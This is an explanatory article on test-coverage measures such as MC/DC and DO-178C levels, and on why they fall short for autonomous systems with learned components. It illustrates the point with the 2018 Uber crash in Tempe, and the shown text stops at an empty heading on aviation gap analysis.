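# Test Coverage for Autonomous Systems and the Safety Engineering That Does Not Yet Exist for Them

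## What test coverage means and what an autonomous system is

Test coverage measures how much of something a set of tests has exercised, such as the lines of a program, a list of written requirements, or the kinds of weather and traffic that a vehicle will meet. Developers of aircraft software have relied on such measures for decades when deciding whether they have tested enough. An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car or a drone, that acts in open surroundings without a person directing each move. Test coverage is harder to measure for these systems because much of their behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules, and the range of things that can happen around them has no obvious limit. Engineers have proposed many coverage measures for them but have not settled on any.

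### Why testers need a coverage measure

Any practical set of tests (a test suite) covers only a sample of what a program can do. A routine that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he allowed exceptions for functions with finitely many inputs, which a tester can prove correct by running every input. The adding routine is such a function, but testing it this way would take too long to be practical.

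Testers run a few inputs and assume that the rest behave alike. Someone who tests an addition routine with 2 + 3 and skips 2 + 4 is reasonably making that assumption. It can fail for two numbers whose sum does not fit in 32 bits, where the routine may return nonsense. Testers call the assumption a uniformity hypothesis, and every coverage measure contains one, because it treats some tests as equivalent and others as different.

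*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA tutorial on aviation software, defines coverage as the extent to which a checking activity has met its objectives. According to the tutorial, the purpose of coverage is to show people when they may stop checking. To serve that purpose, a coverage measure needs a set of items to cover, a way to tell when a test has covered one, and a target at which testing can stop.

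*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) presents this as a checklist, using a simulated driverless car as the example. If roads can leave a junction only in the four compass directions, a junction has 15 possible shapes. The car can also meet four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, heavy lorries and pedestrians. A tester who wants the car to meet each shape once and each kind of road user once has 19 items to check, while one who wants it to meet each kind of road user at each shape has 60. A test suite that includes 45 of those 60 has reached 75% coverage.

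Testers need a rule for deciding when a simulated test has covered a situation, such as a car meeting a lorry at a junction. Alexander and colleagues prefer to count the situation only if, during the simulation, the car meets the lorry at that junction and has to act to avoid breaking a traffic rule. This is stricter than counting any test with a lorry somewhere on the map, and they concede that software to detect such encounters could be difficult to write.

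Aiming for 100% coverage has its own problems. A program with a loop can have infinitely many paths, so nobody can calculate what percentage of them a test suite has covered. For other sets of items, the percentage can be calculated, but no realistic effort will bring it to 100. Alexander and colleagues consider it quite unclear how much confidence a figure below 100 deserves. Even full coverage guarantees little. One of their imagined faults appears only when a lorry comes from the north and the car from the east. The boxes do not record those directions, so a tester could tick all 60 without ever running the dangerous case.

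### What coverage leaves out: right behaviour and failure rates

The simplest measure of code coverage counts how many of the program's statements the tests run. Hayhurst and colleagues use two lines of code to show how little testing this requires. The first line divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y equals 0. The second adds 1 to z if z equals 2 or y is greater than 1.

A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. The value of z falls to 2, then rises to 3. If the programmer had mistakenly typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the same test would still run every statement and end with z = 3, so it would not detect the mistake.

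Coverage would also be 100% if nobody had looked at z. The test oracle is whatever decides that 3 is the right answer. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to William Howden's 1978 work. They define an oracle as a function that takes a record of what the tester did to the system and how the system responded, and returns "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The function may be partial, meaning that it returns no verdict for some records. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge.

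*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes two kinds of oracle error: a miss, where a faulty run passes, and a false alarm, where a correct run fails. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if every run it accepts is correct, which rules out misses, and complete if it accepts every correct run, which rules out false alarms. They note that, in general, no oracle is both.

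A test oracle, the means of deciding whether a result is correct, is much harder to find for a car than for a sum, which arithmetic can check. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, had their simulator flag events such as hitting a parked car, hitting a moving car, leaving the road, and crossing the centre line without justification. These are sensible checks, but a car that stopped on an empty stretch of road and never moved again would trigger none of the four. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) describes deciding whether an autonomous system has met its requirements as potentially immensely difficult. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) says it is unclear whether the usual way of labelling a simulated drive safe or unsafe is a meaningful oracle in general.

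Aviation practice requires an oracle for coverage. Under the guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote, code counts as exercised only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirement it serves. Most coverage measures proposed for autonomous systems have no such rule, so a reader who sees a high coverage figure should ask what the oracle was.

Reliability, meaning how often the system fails in use, is also different from coverage. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that tells dogs from cats in photographs. It gets 95% of cats right and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at about 3 to 4, and on that mix the program would score 90.7%. If the items to cover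 are "dog" and "cat", both testers achieved full coverage, but both reported the wrong accuracy. To estimate reliability, the test cases have to appear in the same proportions as in real use. Coverage doesn't require this, and a test suite built for coverage will usually contain a much higher proportion of rare cases than real use does.

### The conventional safety engineering chain

In conventional safety engineering, coverage comes late in a series of steps. Engineers first identify hazards, the ways the system could do harm, and then derive requirements from them, usually in layers. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a wheeled robot whose top-level requirement is that it must not touch a human while moving above some speed. A lower-level requirement, which a programmer can implement, is that the robot must send a maximum-braking command to every wheel motor within 0.1 seconds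 of detecting a solid object that it would hit in two seconds.

Programmers then implement the requirements, and testers write tests for each one, using the requirement as the oracle. In the aviation process that Hayhurst and colleagues describe, engineers first check that every requirement has tests, and only then measure how much of the code those tests ran. For the most critical software, the second check includes modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Code that no test has reached may point to a missing test or a missing requirement, or it may do something nobody asked for. Finding such unrequested code is a large part of why the check exists.

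Somebody eventually has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence that includes test results and coverage figures. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), which uses the broader term "assurance case", lists cars, healthcare, railways and aerospace among the fields that rely on such arguments.

Each step depends on the one before it, so a hazard that nobody identified leads to no requirement and no test. The omission does not lower the requirements coverage figure.

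### Autonomous systems and their surroundings

Alexander and colleagues describe autonomous robots by two features that matter for testing: they get themselves into a wide range of situations, and no human supervises them closely. The class is broad. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) mentions vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers and farm equipment alongside self-driving cars, and *SCALOFT* (2025) deals with a drone that flies inside a mine.

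For road vehicles, the term is automated driving system (ADS), meaning a system that performs the whole driving task, which UN News (2026) lists as steering, accelerating, decelerating and signalling. New international rules, circulated by the United Nations (2026) as draft Regulation No. 185, require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human. This requirement is demanding as a test oracle because someone must first decide what a competent human would have done.

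Most of these machines contain at least one learned component, typically a neural network that picks out obstacles in camera images. No programmer writes the network's rules. Instead, an algorithm adjusts its many numerical parameters until it labels as many training images correctly as possible, and the individual parameters have no meaning that an engineer could interpret. Wiesbrock argues that this changes what a failed test means. A programmer can fix a conventional program by finding and correcting the faulty line, but a network that mistakes a cat for a dog has no such line. Its makers can retrain it, but some errors will always remain, and one failed test shows neither that the network is defective nor how often it will fail.

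A driverless car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it was designed for, including the roads, weather, speeds and traffic. Both ODD and ADS are terms from a taxonomy by the engineering body SAE International. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) points out that the taxonomy is descriptive and sets no performance requirements. An ODD marks the outer boundary of what tests ought to cover, but it does not divide the conditions within that boundary into items that can be counted.

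Researchers use the terms "situation" and "scenario" inconsistently. Mühlenstädt and Bause report one definition in which a situation is everything that bears on a road user's choice of behaviour at a given moment, including goals, and a scenario is a development over time. Hawkins and Alexander define a situation as a starting state together with rules for how the world changes from it, so many different sequences can follow, while a scenario is a single sequence. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed the field and listed unstandardised terminology first among its research gaps. The definitions still share a common core that is enough for most purposes. A situation is the state of the system and its surroundings that the system must handle, described by chosen features, and a scenario is a sequence of situations over time,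 with actors and events.

### A driverless car at a crossing without signals

At a crossing without traffic lights, a driverless car's software has to infer from the movements of others who will go first. Tahir and Alexander (2021) note in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* that intersections have some of the highest accident rates on the road. Ten conditions with four values each roughly describe what the car may face at such a crossing.

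| Condition | Four values |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night with street lamps, night without |
| Rain | none, light, moderate, heavy |
| Road surface | dry, wet, icy, loose gravel |
| Pedestrian speed | standing, slow walk, brisk walk, running |
| Occlusion (share of the side road hidden from view) | none, a quarter, half, nearly all |
| Crossing vehicle | car, bicycle, motorcycle, lorry |
| Speed of crossing vehicle | 15, 30, 45, 60 km/h |
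| Time until that vehicle reaches the crossing | 2, 4, 6, 8 seconds |
| The car's own speed | 10, 20, 30, 40 km/h |
| Planned manoeuvre | straight on, left, right, U-turn |

One value from each row describes a situation, so there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible situations. At ten seconds per simulated test, a single computer could test them all in about four months. With ten more conditions of four values each, it would need roughly 350,000 years.

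The table is also crude. Some of its combinations cannot occur, such as heavy rain on a dry road, and it leaves out snow and police officers waving traffic through. No row describes a scenario, which is a course of events. In one scenario, a lorry stops short of the line, the car begins to pull out, and a pedestrian whom the lorry had hidden starts to run. The number of possible scenarios has no natural limit.

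The items to be covered for this car might be the statements in its code, the requirements its makers wrote, the neurons in its vision network, the 40 single values in the table, the million combinations, or some catalogue of scenarios. The same test suite would score differently on each. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, developers in practice mostly argue coverage for one factor at a time, or for two or three together at most.

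On its page *Autonomous Systems Assurance* (2016, last updated in March 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the existing statistical and structural measures "terribly inadequate" for many of the problems that autonomous systems pose. Because measures of code structure do not apply to many learned components, NIST suggests that coverage of the input conditions may be the only way to judge whether the tests were adequate. NIST has an interest in this suggestion because it develops tools for measuring such coverage. Someone would also still have to choose the conditions and their values, which leaves open what set of items the tests of this car should cover and who has agreed on it.

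## How coverage is measured in conventional safety-critical software

Developers of aircraft software measure test coverage against an agreed set of items, first the written requirements and then parts of the code. The rules are in DO-178C, the guidance that developers normally follow to get airborne software approved. It replaced DO-178B in 2011 and kept the same coverage measures for the same levels of risk, so studies of DO-178B remain relevant.

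### Requirements coverage

Requirements coverage is the share of the written requirements that the tests check. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that each requirement needs tests with normal inputs and robustness tests with abnormal inputs. A list of requirements is finite, so testers can complete it. They can also start planning tests before the code exists.

A test suite can cover every requirement and still leave much of the program untested, because programmers decide many things that the requirements don't mention. A requirement may say that a heater must hold a certain temperature, while the programmer decides what happens when the sensor returns no reading. Under DO-178B, developers must record such decisions as "derived requirements" and test those too. An unrecorded decision gets no test, but requirements coverage can still reach 100%. Vague requirements can also leave code untested,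 because a single test can count as covering a requirement that took many branches of code to implement. Engineers therefore also measure how much of the code the tests ran.

### Statements, decisions and conditions

Suppose a car should brake when it is moving and either its radar or its camera reports an obstacle. The code is "if (A or B) and C then brake", where A is the radar report, B is the camera report and C is movement. A, B and C are conditions, which are true-or-false expressions that contain no "and", "or" or "not". The whole expression "(A or B) and C" is a decision.

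Three letters describe each test. For example, TFT means that the radar reports an obstacle, the camera does not, and the car is moving. The car should brake in three of the eight combinations: TTT, TFT and FTT. The usual measures of code coverage require very different numbers of tests for this one line.

| Coverage measure | What the tests must do | Tests that are enough here | A fault these tests would miss |
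|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Run every statement | TFT | The car brakes all the time |
| Decision | Make the decision true and false | TFT, FFT | The code looks only at the radar |
| Condition | Make each condition true and false | TTF, FFT | The car never brakes |
| Condition/decision | Meet both of the previous two demands | TTT, FFF | The car brakes only if both sensors report an obstacle |
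| MC/DC | Also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own | TFT, FTT, FFT, TFF | The car does not brake if both sensors report an obstacle |
| Multiple-condition | Run every combination | All eight | None in the logic of this decision |

Condition coverage does not guarantee decision coverage, though it sounds stricter. In this example, its two tests both leave the decision false, so the braking command never runs. Condition/decision coverage fixes this by also requiring tests that make the decision both true and false. However, two tests can meet that requirement by flipping all three conditions at once, which doesn't show which condition changed the decision.

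MC/DC deals with this by requiring a pair of tests for each condition. In the strict form, only that condition changes between the two tests, and the decision's outcome changes with it.

| Condition | Car brakes | Car does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| A (radar) | TFT | FFT |
| B (camera) | FTT | FFT |
| C (movement) | TFT | TFF |

The three pairs need only four tests instead of six, because TFT and FFT each belong to two pairs.

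In the strict form, n conditions need at least n + 1 tests. Each condition has a pair of tests that differ only in that condition. Drawing each test as a dot and joining each pair with a line gives n lines, each of which changes a different condition. The lines can't form a loop, because returning to the starting dot would mean undoing a change that only one line can make. Lines without loops connect at least one more dot than there are lines. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* lists the n + 1 tests for conditions joined by "and". One test makes every condition true, and each of the others makes a single condition false.

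Multiple-condition coverage needs 2^n tests for a decision with n conditions. With 36 conditions, that would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second, while the minimum of 37 tests for MC/DC would take less than half a second. Decisions this long exist but are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of 20,256 logical expressions in the software of five airborne systems. About 81% had only one condition, and for those MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage. Only 296, or 1.5%, had six or more conditions, where MC/DC starts to need far fewer tests than multiple-condition coverage.

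Because MC/DC uses fewer tests, it can miss errors. Three conditions allow 256 different rules for when to brake, and 16 of those rules, 15 of them wrong, give the right answer on all four MC/DC tests. One of the wrong rules brakes when exactly one sensor reports an obstacle but drives on when both do, which is probably when braking matters most. In *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC) Criterion*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Chilenski (2001) concludes that MC/DC has a high probability of detecting errors for the number of tests it needs, but is not guaranteed to detect them all.

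### How the way code is written changes the score

The strict form of MC/DC cannot be met when a condition appears twice. In "(A and B) or (A and C)", DO-178B counts each A as a separate condition, and no tester can change one A while holding the other fixed. Chilenski describes a looser form, masking MC/DC, which lets the other conditions change as long as those changes cannot affect the result. This form sometimes needs fewer than n + 1 tests. For "(A or B) and (C or D)", the four tests TFTF, FTFT, FFTF and TFFF are enough.

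Programmers can also change the number of tests they need by rewriting a line. Hayhurst and colleagues show this with a decision of the same shape as the braking rule. Suppose the programmer splits the rule in two, first storing "A or B" as X and then braking if "X and C". The tests TFT, FTF and FFT satisfy MC/DC for each line separately. The car behaves as before, but the camera reports an obstacle only in the test where the car is standing still, so no test shows the camera alone stopping a moving car.

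Translating source code into machine code adds another discrepancy. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by the software testing author Boris Beizer that tests covering every source statement might run 75% or less of the resulting machine-level statements. For level A software, DO-178B therefore calls for extra checks on any machine code that developers cannot trace to the source.

### What the standards ask for

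DO-178C sorts software into levels by the worst that a failure could do to the aircraft. The demands for coverage rise with the level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements that need tests | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | High-level and low-level | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | High-level and low-level | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | High-level and low-level | Statement |
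| D | Minor | High-level | None |

High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them.

IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262, which adapts it for cars, use the same measures. According to LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, both recommend MC/DC at their highest safety integrity levels. *SWE-219*, in NASA's software engineering handbook, lists them as requiring it, at level D of ISO 26262 and levels 1 to 3 of IEC 61508. The details of this list are unreliable. It omits level 4 of IEC 61508, which would be an odd exemption because that level is the most critical. The page also says that DO-178B requires MC/DC at levels A and B, while the tutorial on this rule by Hayhurst and colleagues gives only level A.

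NASA's rule for its own projects is stricter than any of these. Every software component that a project identifies as safety-critical needs 100% MC/DC, however small the project. A team that falls short must explain why and get a waiver from NASA's technical authorities. The handbook acknowledges that full MC/DC may not be achievable for operating systems bought from outside suppliers, and allows projects to rely on the supplier's certification and track record if they test the critical functions thoroughly.

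NASA justifies the rule partly by claiming that 100% MC/DC ensures thorough testing of all execution paths. That claim is too strong, because tests can satisfy MC/DC without running every path. For example, two consecutive "if" statements with one condition each create four paths. One test with both conditions true and another with both false satisfy MC/DC but run only two of the four paths.

### What engineers do about a gap

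Under DO-178C, engineers measure code coverage to check tests they have already derived from the requirements. When the tool reports a line that no test has run, the guidance does not allow them to write a test from the code just to run that line. Hayhurst and colleagues give two reasons. Someone who writes a test from the code tends to take whatever the code does as the expected result, so the test passes even if the code is wrong. Such tests also cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement, because there is no code for that requirement.

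The right response to a coverage gap depends on its cause. If only a test is missing, engineers write one based on the requirement. If the requirement is missing too, they add it first and then test against it. If the code serves no purpose or can never run, they remove it.

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, found several kinds of gap in one program. The program was about 6,000 lines of C code that kept HETE-2, a small satellite built to study gamma-ray bursts, pointing in the right direction. The testers ran tests based on the specification and then measured MC/DC.

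Much of the code that the tests never ran was for handling errors. The satellite carried two magnetometers in case one failed, but no test had included such a failure, so the software had never switched between them. The testers had not simulated faulty sensor data either. The team needed new tests for these cases. The tests also missed a function for limiting the satellite's magnetic torque. It turned out to be unnecessary because another part of the program already did the job, and the team removed dead code of this kind. A third gap arose because programmers had not carried a change through the whole program. A line that chose between figures for folded and open solar panels still relied on an old condition.

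### Evidence that coverage finds faults

Dupuy and Leveson tried to settle a dispute over whether MC/DC is worth its cost. Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which more than 75% of respondents said the MC/DC requirement was difficult to meet and 74% said its cost was substantial or nearly prohibitive. Many in the industry also claimed that MC/DC found few errors.

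On HETE-2, the tests that the team added to reach MC/DC took about 40% of the total testing time. These tests found important errors that the specification-based tests had missed. According to Dupuy and Leveson, condition/decision coverage, a weaker measure, would not have caught some of those errors. Reaching MC/DC was not much harder than reaching condition/decision coverage.

This is good evidence that looking for gaps is useful, but weaker evidence for MC/DC in particular. Statement coverage would have exposed some of the same gaps, because the tests had never run the code involved. The study also had no comparison group in which testers spent the same time on extra tests chosen some other way. Dupuy and Leveson call the study one data point.

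Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, addressed the problem of comparison on a much larger scale. They took five open-source Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines, and drew tests at random from each program's existing test suite to make 31,000 smaller suites with fixed sizes of 3, 10, 30 or more tests. To measure how well the suites found faults, they used mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a reversed condition. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it.

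Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the correlation with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if ranking the suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by mutants killed, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 across the five programs. But suites with more tests tend to have higher coverage and kill more mutants, so the researchers then compared only suites of the same size. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, tau fell to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and the kind of coverage.

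They also scored each suite by the share of mutants it killed among only those in code it had run. With suite size held fixed, coverage was generally only weakly linked to this second score. The score leaves out faults in code the suite never reached, which are the faults coverage is best at pointing to, so the weak link is less damaging to coverage than it sounds.

The kind of coverage made little difference. Statement coverage, decision coverage and a demanding measure closely related to MC/DC ranked the suites in almost the same order. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the MC/DC rule in DO-178B might therefore raise costs without raising quality. But even the complete test suites of the five programs scored only 9% to 70% on the demanding measure, so the experiment could not show what happens near 100%. They acknowledge that some earlier studies found a benefit only at very high coverage.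 They doubt that this benefit would help most developers, but developers of level A software have to reach such coverage anyway.

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), by Rahul Gopinath and others, was presented at the same conference and seemed to contradict them. It compared many projects with one another instead of comparing many suites for one project. Statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed well, and better than block, branch or path coverage did.

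Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on an explanation, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020). The paper argues that holding suite size fixed is the wrong way to isolate the effect of coverage. Size and coverage rise together, so fixing size removes much of the variation in coverage and makes its correlation with fault detection look weaker. Drawing tests at random to reach a fixed size is also unrealistic, because developers write a test when they have added a feature, fixed a bug, or seen a gap in a coverage report.

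Chen and colleagues add a statistical objection to studies that record only whether a suite found one particular fault. In their data, 23 of 6,068 available tests could detect one real fault. A random tenth of the 6,068 would include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. When nearly every suite detects the fault, the maximum possible correlation between detection and any other quantity falls, in this case from 1 to 0.56. This objection does not apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted kills across thousands of mutants, but the arguments about fixed size and random selection do.

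Chen and colleagues then ran a more realistic experiment on 231 real faults from Java programs. They built test suites one test at a time, keeping a test only if it increased coverage. These suites were more likely to find the fault than random suites of the same size. They also did at least as well as suites chosen to kill mutants until they reached full coverage. After that, coverage could no longer guide the choice of tests, while suites chosen to kill mutants kept improving. The researchers also took suites that could find the fault and kept only enough tests to preserve full coverage. Many of the reduced suites could no longer find it.

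So coverage is useful for choosing the next test, but high coverage is a poor reason to stop testing. Inozemtseva and Holmes similarly concluded in 2014 that low coverage can reveal an inadequate test suite, but high coverage does not show that a suite is effective. None of the Java experiments tested the aviation process, in which engineers write tests from requirements and investigate every gap. The HETE-2 study comes closest to that process, but it examined only one program.

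### Wrong and missing requirements

Even full coverage of the code and the requirements cannot show that the requirements were right. NASA's handbook gives the example of an emergency brake that must come on when a sensor reading is above a threshold and an override switch is off. Three tests satisfy MC/DC. If the requirement has the wrong threshold, the programmer will copy it into the code, the tester will copy it into the tests, and all three tests will pass. On HETE-2, specification-based tests caught a threshold that was a thousand times too large, but only because the specification had the correct value and the mistake was in the code.

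Missing requirements are even harder to notice. Hayhurst and colleagues mention two ways to program a monitor for a traffic light. One version reports red when the red lamp is lit, and the other when neither the green nor the yellow lamp is lit. Both versions pass if a tester lights each lamp in turn, and those three tests also satisfy MC/DC for the second version. In a power cut, all the lamps go dark, and the second version reports a red light while the first does not. If the requirements don't include a dark signal, the tests won't either, and every coverage figure will still be 100%.

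## Why code coverage says little about an autonomous system

Code coverage is useful for hand-written software because the code contains the programmers' decisions. In an autonomous system, learned behaviour and an open environment weaken every step of the conventional process, from setting requirements to measuring coverage.

### The behaviour is in the weights

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, a number set during training, then adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total.

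A single neuron can replace the braking rule "(A or B) and C", where A is the radar report, B is the camera report and C is movement. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the car brakes if A + B + 2C is greater than 2.5. This gives the same result as the rule for all eight combinations of inputs.

Suppose training wrongly gave the camera a weight of 0 instead of 1, so the car ignores its camera. MC/DC would catch this fault in the hand-written rule, because in one of its four tests the car is moving and only the camera reports an obstacle. But the neuron's code contains a single comparison, so MC/DC needs only two tests, one on each side of the threshold. TFT and FFT are enough, and the faulty car passes both.

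A neural network can have millions of weights, but the code that runs it mostly repeats the same arithmetic. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code for most of the networks tested. That input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, so the paper proposed counting activated neurons instead. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) also concludes that one test case can reach full code coverage. The program calculates every neuron's output for every image, even when that output is zero.

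DO-178C has a rule for behaviour that comes from data. Developers can keep settings such as configuration tables in a separate file if they verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) considers such verification practical for small sets of settings but impossible for a large network, whose weights people cannot interpret.

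### Requirements that nobody can break down

The wheeled robot in the first section had to brake within 0.1 seconds of detecting a solid object, and the hard part of that requirement is the detection. To break "detect pedestrians" down in the same way, engineers would need rules about pixels that work for a person in a wheelchair, under an umbrella or pushing a bicycle. Nobody knows how to write such rules, so developers train a neural network instead.

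DO-178C calls for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match a network's weights to particular functions, so a network cannot meet this objective. They suggest treating the trained network itself as the low-level requirement, because its arithmetic is detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. Tests can then check that the code on the aircraft gives the same outputs as the trained network. But if the network fails to recognise someone pushing a bicycle, correct code will reproduce the failure and pass those tests.

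Developers can still write testable requirements at a higher level. They can require a network to find a stated share of pedestrians within a stated distance, then measure its performance on images held out from training. That requirement counts as one item in requirements coverage, where a conventional program might have had hundreds. Any set of pedestrian images covers the item, even if none shows a wheelchair or a dark road.

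### Too many inputs and no list of right answers

The ten conditions at the crossing in the first section gave 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations before anything moved. A vision network receives pixels instead of those ten values, and the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits even for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades.

Conventional programs can have enormous input ranges too, but their branches sort the inputs into groups. If two inputs take the same path through the code, a tester has some reason to expect the program to handle them alike. The code for a neural network puts every image through the same arithmetic, so it provides no such groups. Pei and colleagues found a steering network that correctly turned left in one image but turned right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker copy, even though both images took the same path through the code.

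NIST's *Autonomous Systems* describes a fatal crash that involved a rare combination of a white lorry, a bright sky, and the lorry's height and angle. NIST considers testing and assurance of autonomous systems with neural networks an unsolved problem.

A tester who has chosen good images still needs to know the right output for each one. Pei and colleagues point out that labelling images by hand is very expensive and can be hard even for experts. They avoided it by giving the same image to several networks built for the same job. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. Using disagreement in place of a test oracle, they found thousands of errors in 15 networks. The method misses mistakes that all the networks share, which may well occur if the networks learned from similar data.

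### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did from the car's records.

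| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
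| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, and the system reported no sensor or system failure. The software normally used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded them each time the object's classification changed. It then based the prediction on the usual goal for the new type of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was.

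The software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only from their measured speed, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have required braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. After that second, the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften a crash the car could no longer avoid, so the software sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

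The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures as a contributing factor.

Full code coverage would not have exposed the missing case. In a simplified version of the rules that the NTSB describes, a tester could run every branch with a car, a cyclist, a pedestrian at a crosswalk, a pedestrian on the pavement and a plastic bag, as long as one of them changed classification and triggered the rule for discarding earlier positions. Coverage would reach 100% without a test of anyone crossing the road away from a crosswalk, because the software had no branch for giving such a person the goal of crossing.

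Uber's staff knew that people crossed there and elsewhere. Its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. Uber's test cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times. A conventional safety process should have turned that knowledge into a requirement and then a test, and the failure to do so came before anyone could have measured coverage.

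### Actions and updates that change the test

The Volvo's built-in emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walk. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

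The car's braking therefore changed where she was when the car reached her. A test that shows recorded images to a vision network leaves out this effect, because the next image is the same whatever the network does. Code coverage also doesn't measure timing. The line that commands braking counts as covered whether it runs 1.4 or 0.2 seconds before impact.

Simulation can include the effects of braking, but somebody has to decide how other people would respond. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a woman who walked in a straight line at constant speed. A real pedestrian might stop or run when she notices the car slowing.

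Uber later changed its software so that it kept an object's earlier positions, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks and no longer suppressed emergency braking. The company then simulated the crash with a September 2018 version. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reported that this version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests the changes fixed the problem in this situation, but it doesn't show how well the new version would have handled everything else that earlier versions had encountered on those 50,000 trips.

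When programmers change conventional code, they can find the altered lines and rerun the tests that depend on them. Retraining a network can change every weight without changing a line of code, so programmers have no short list of tests to rerun. Pei and colleagues improved the accuracy of some networks by up to 3% by retraining them on images their method had generated. But a network can become more accurate overall and still get some images wrong that it used to get right.

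It is safest to assume that every earlier result needs checking again. Repeating 50,000 road trips takes far more work than rerunning a stored set of images. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency takes a similar view of changes to the hardware or software that runs a network. Under its guidance, such a change calls for a new analysis of what needs reassessing, and an earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

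### The gap analysis in aviation

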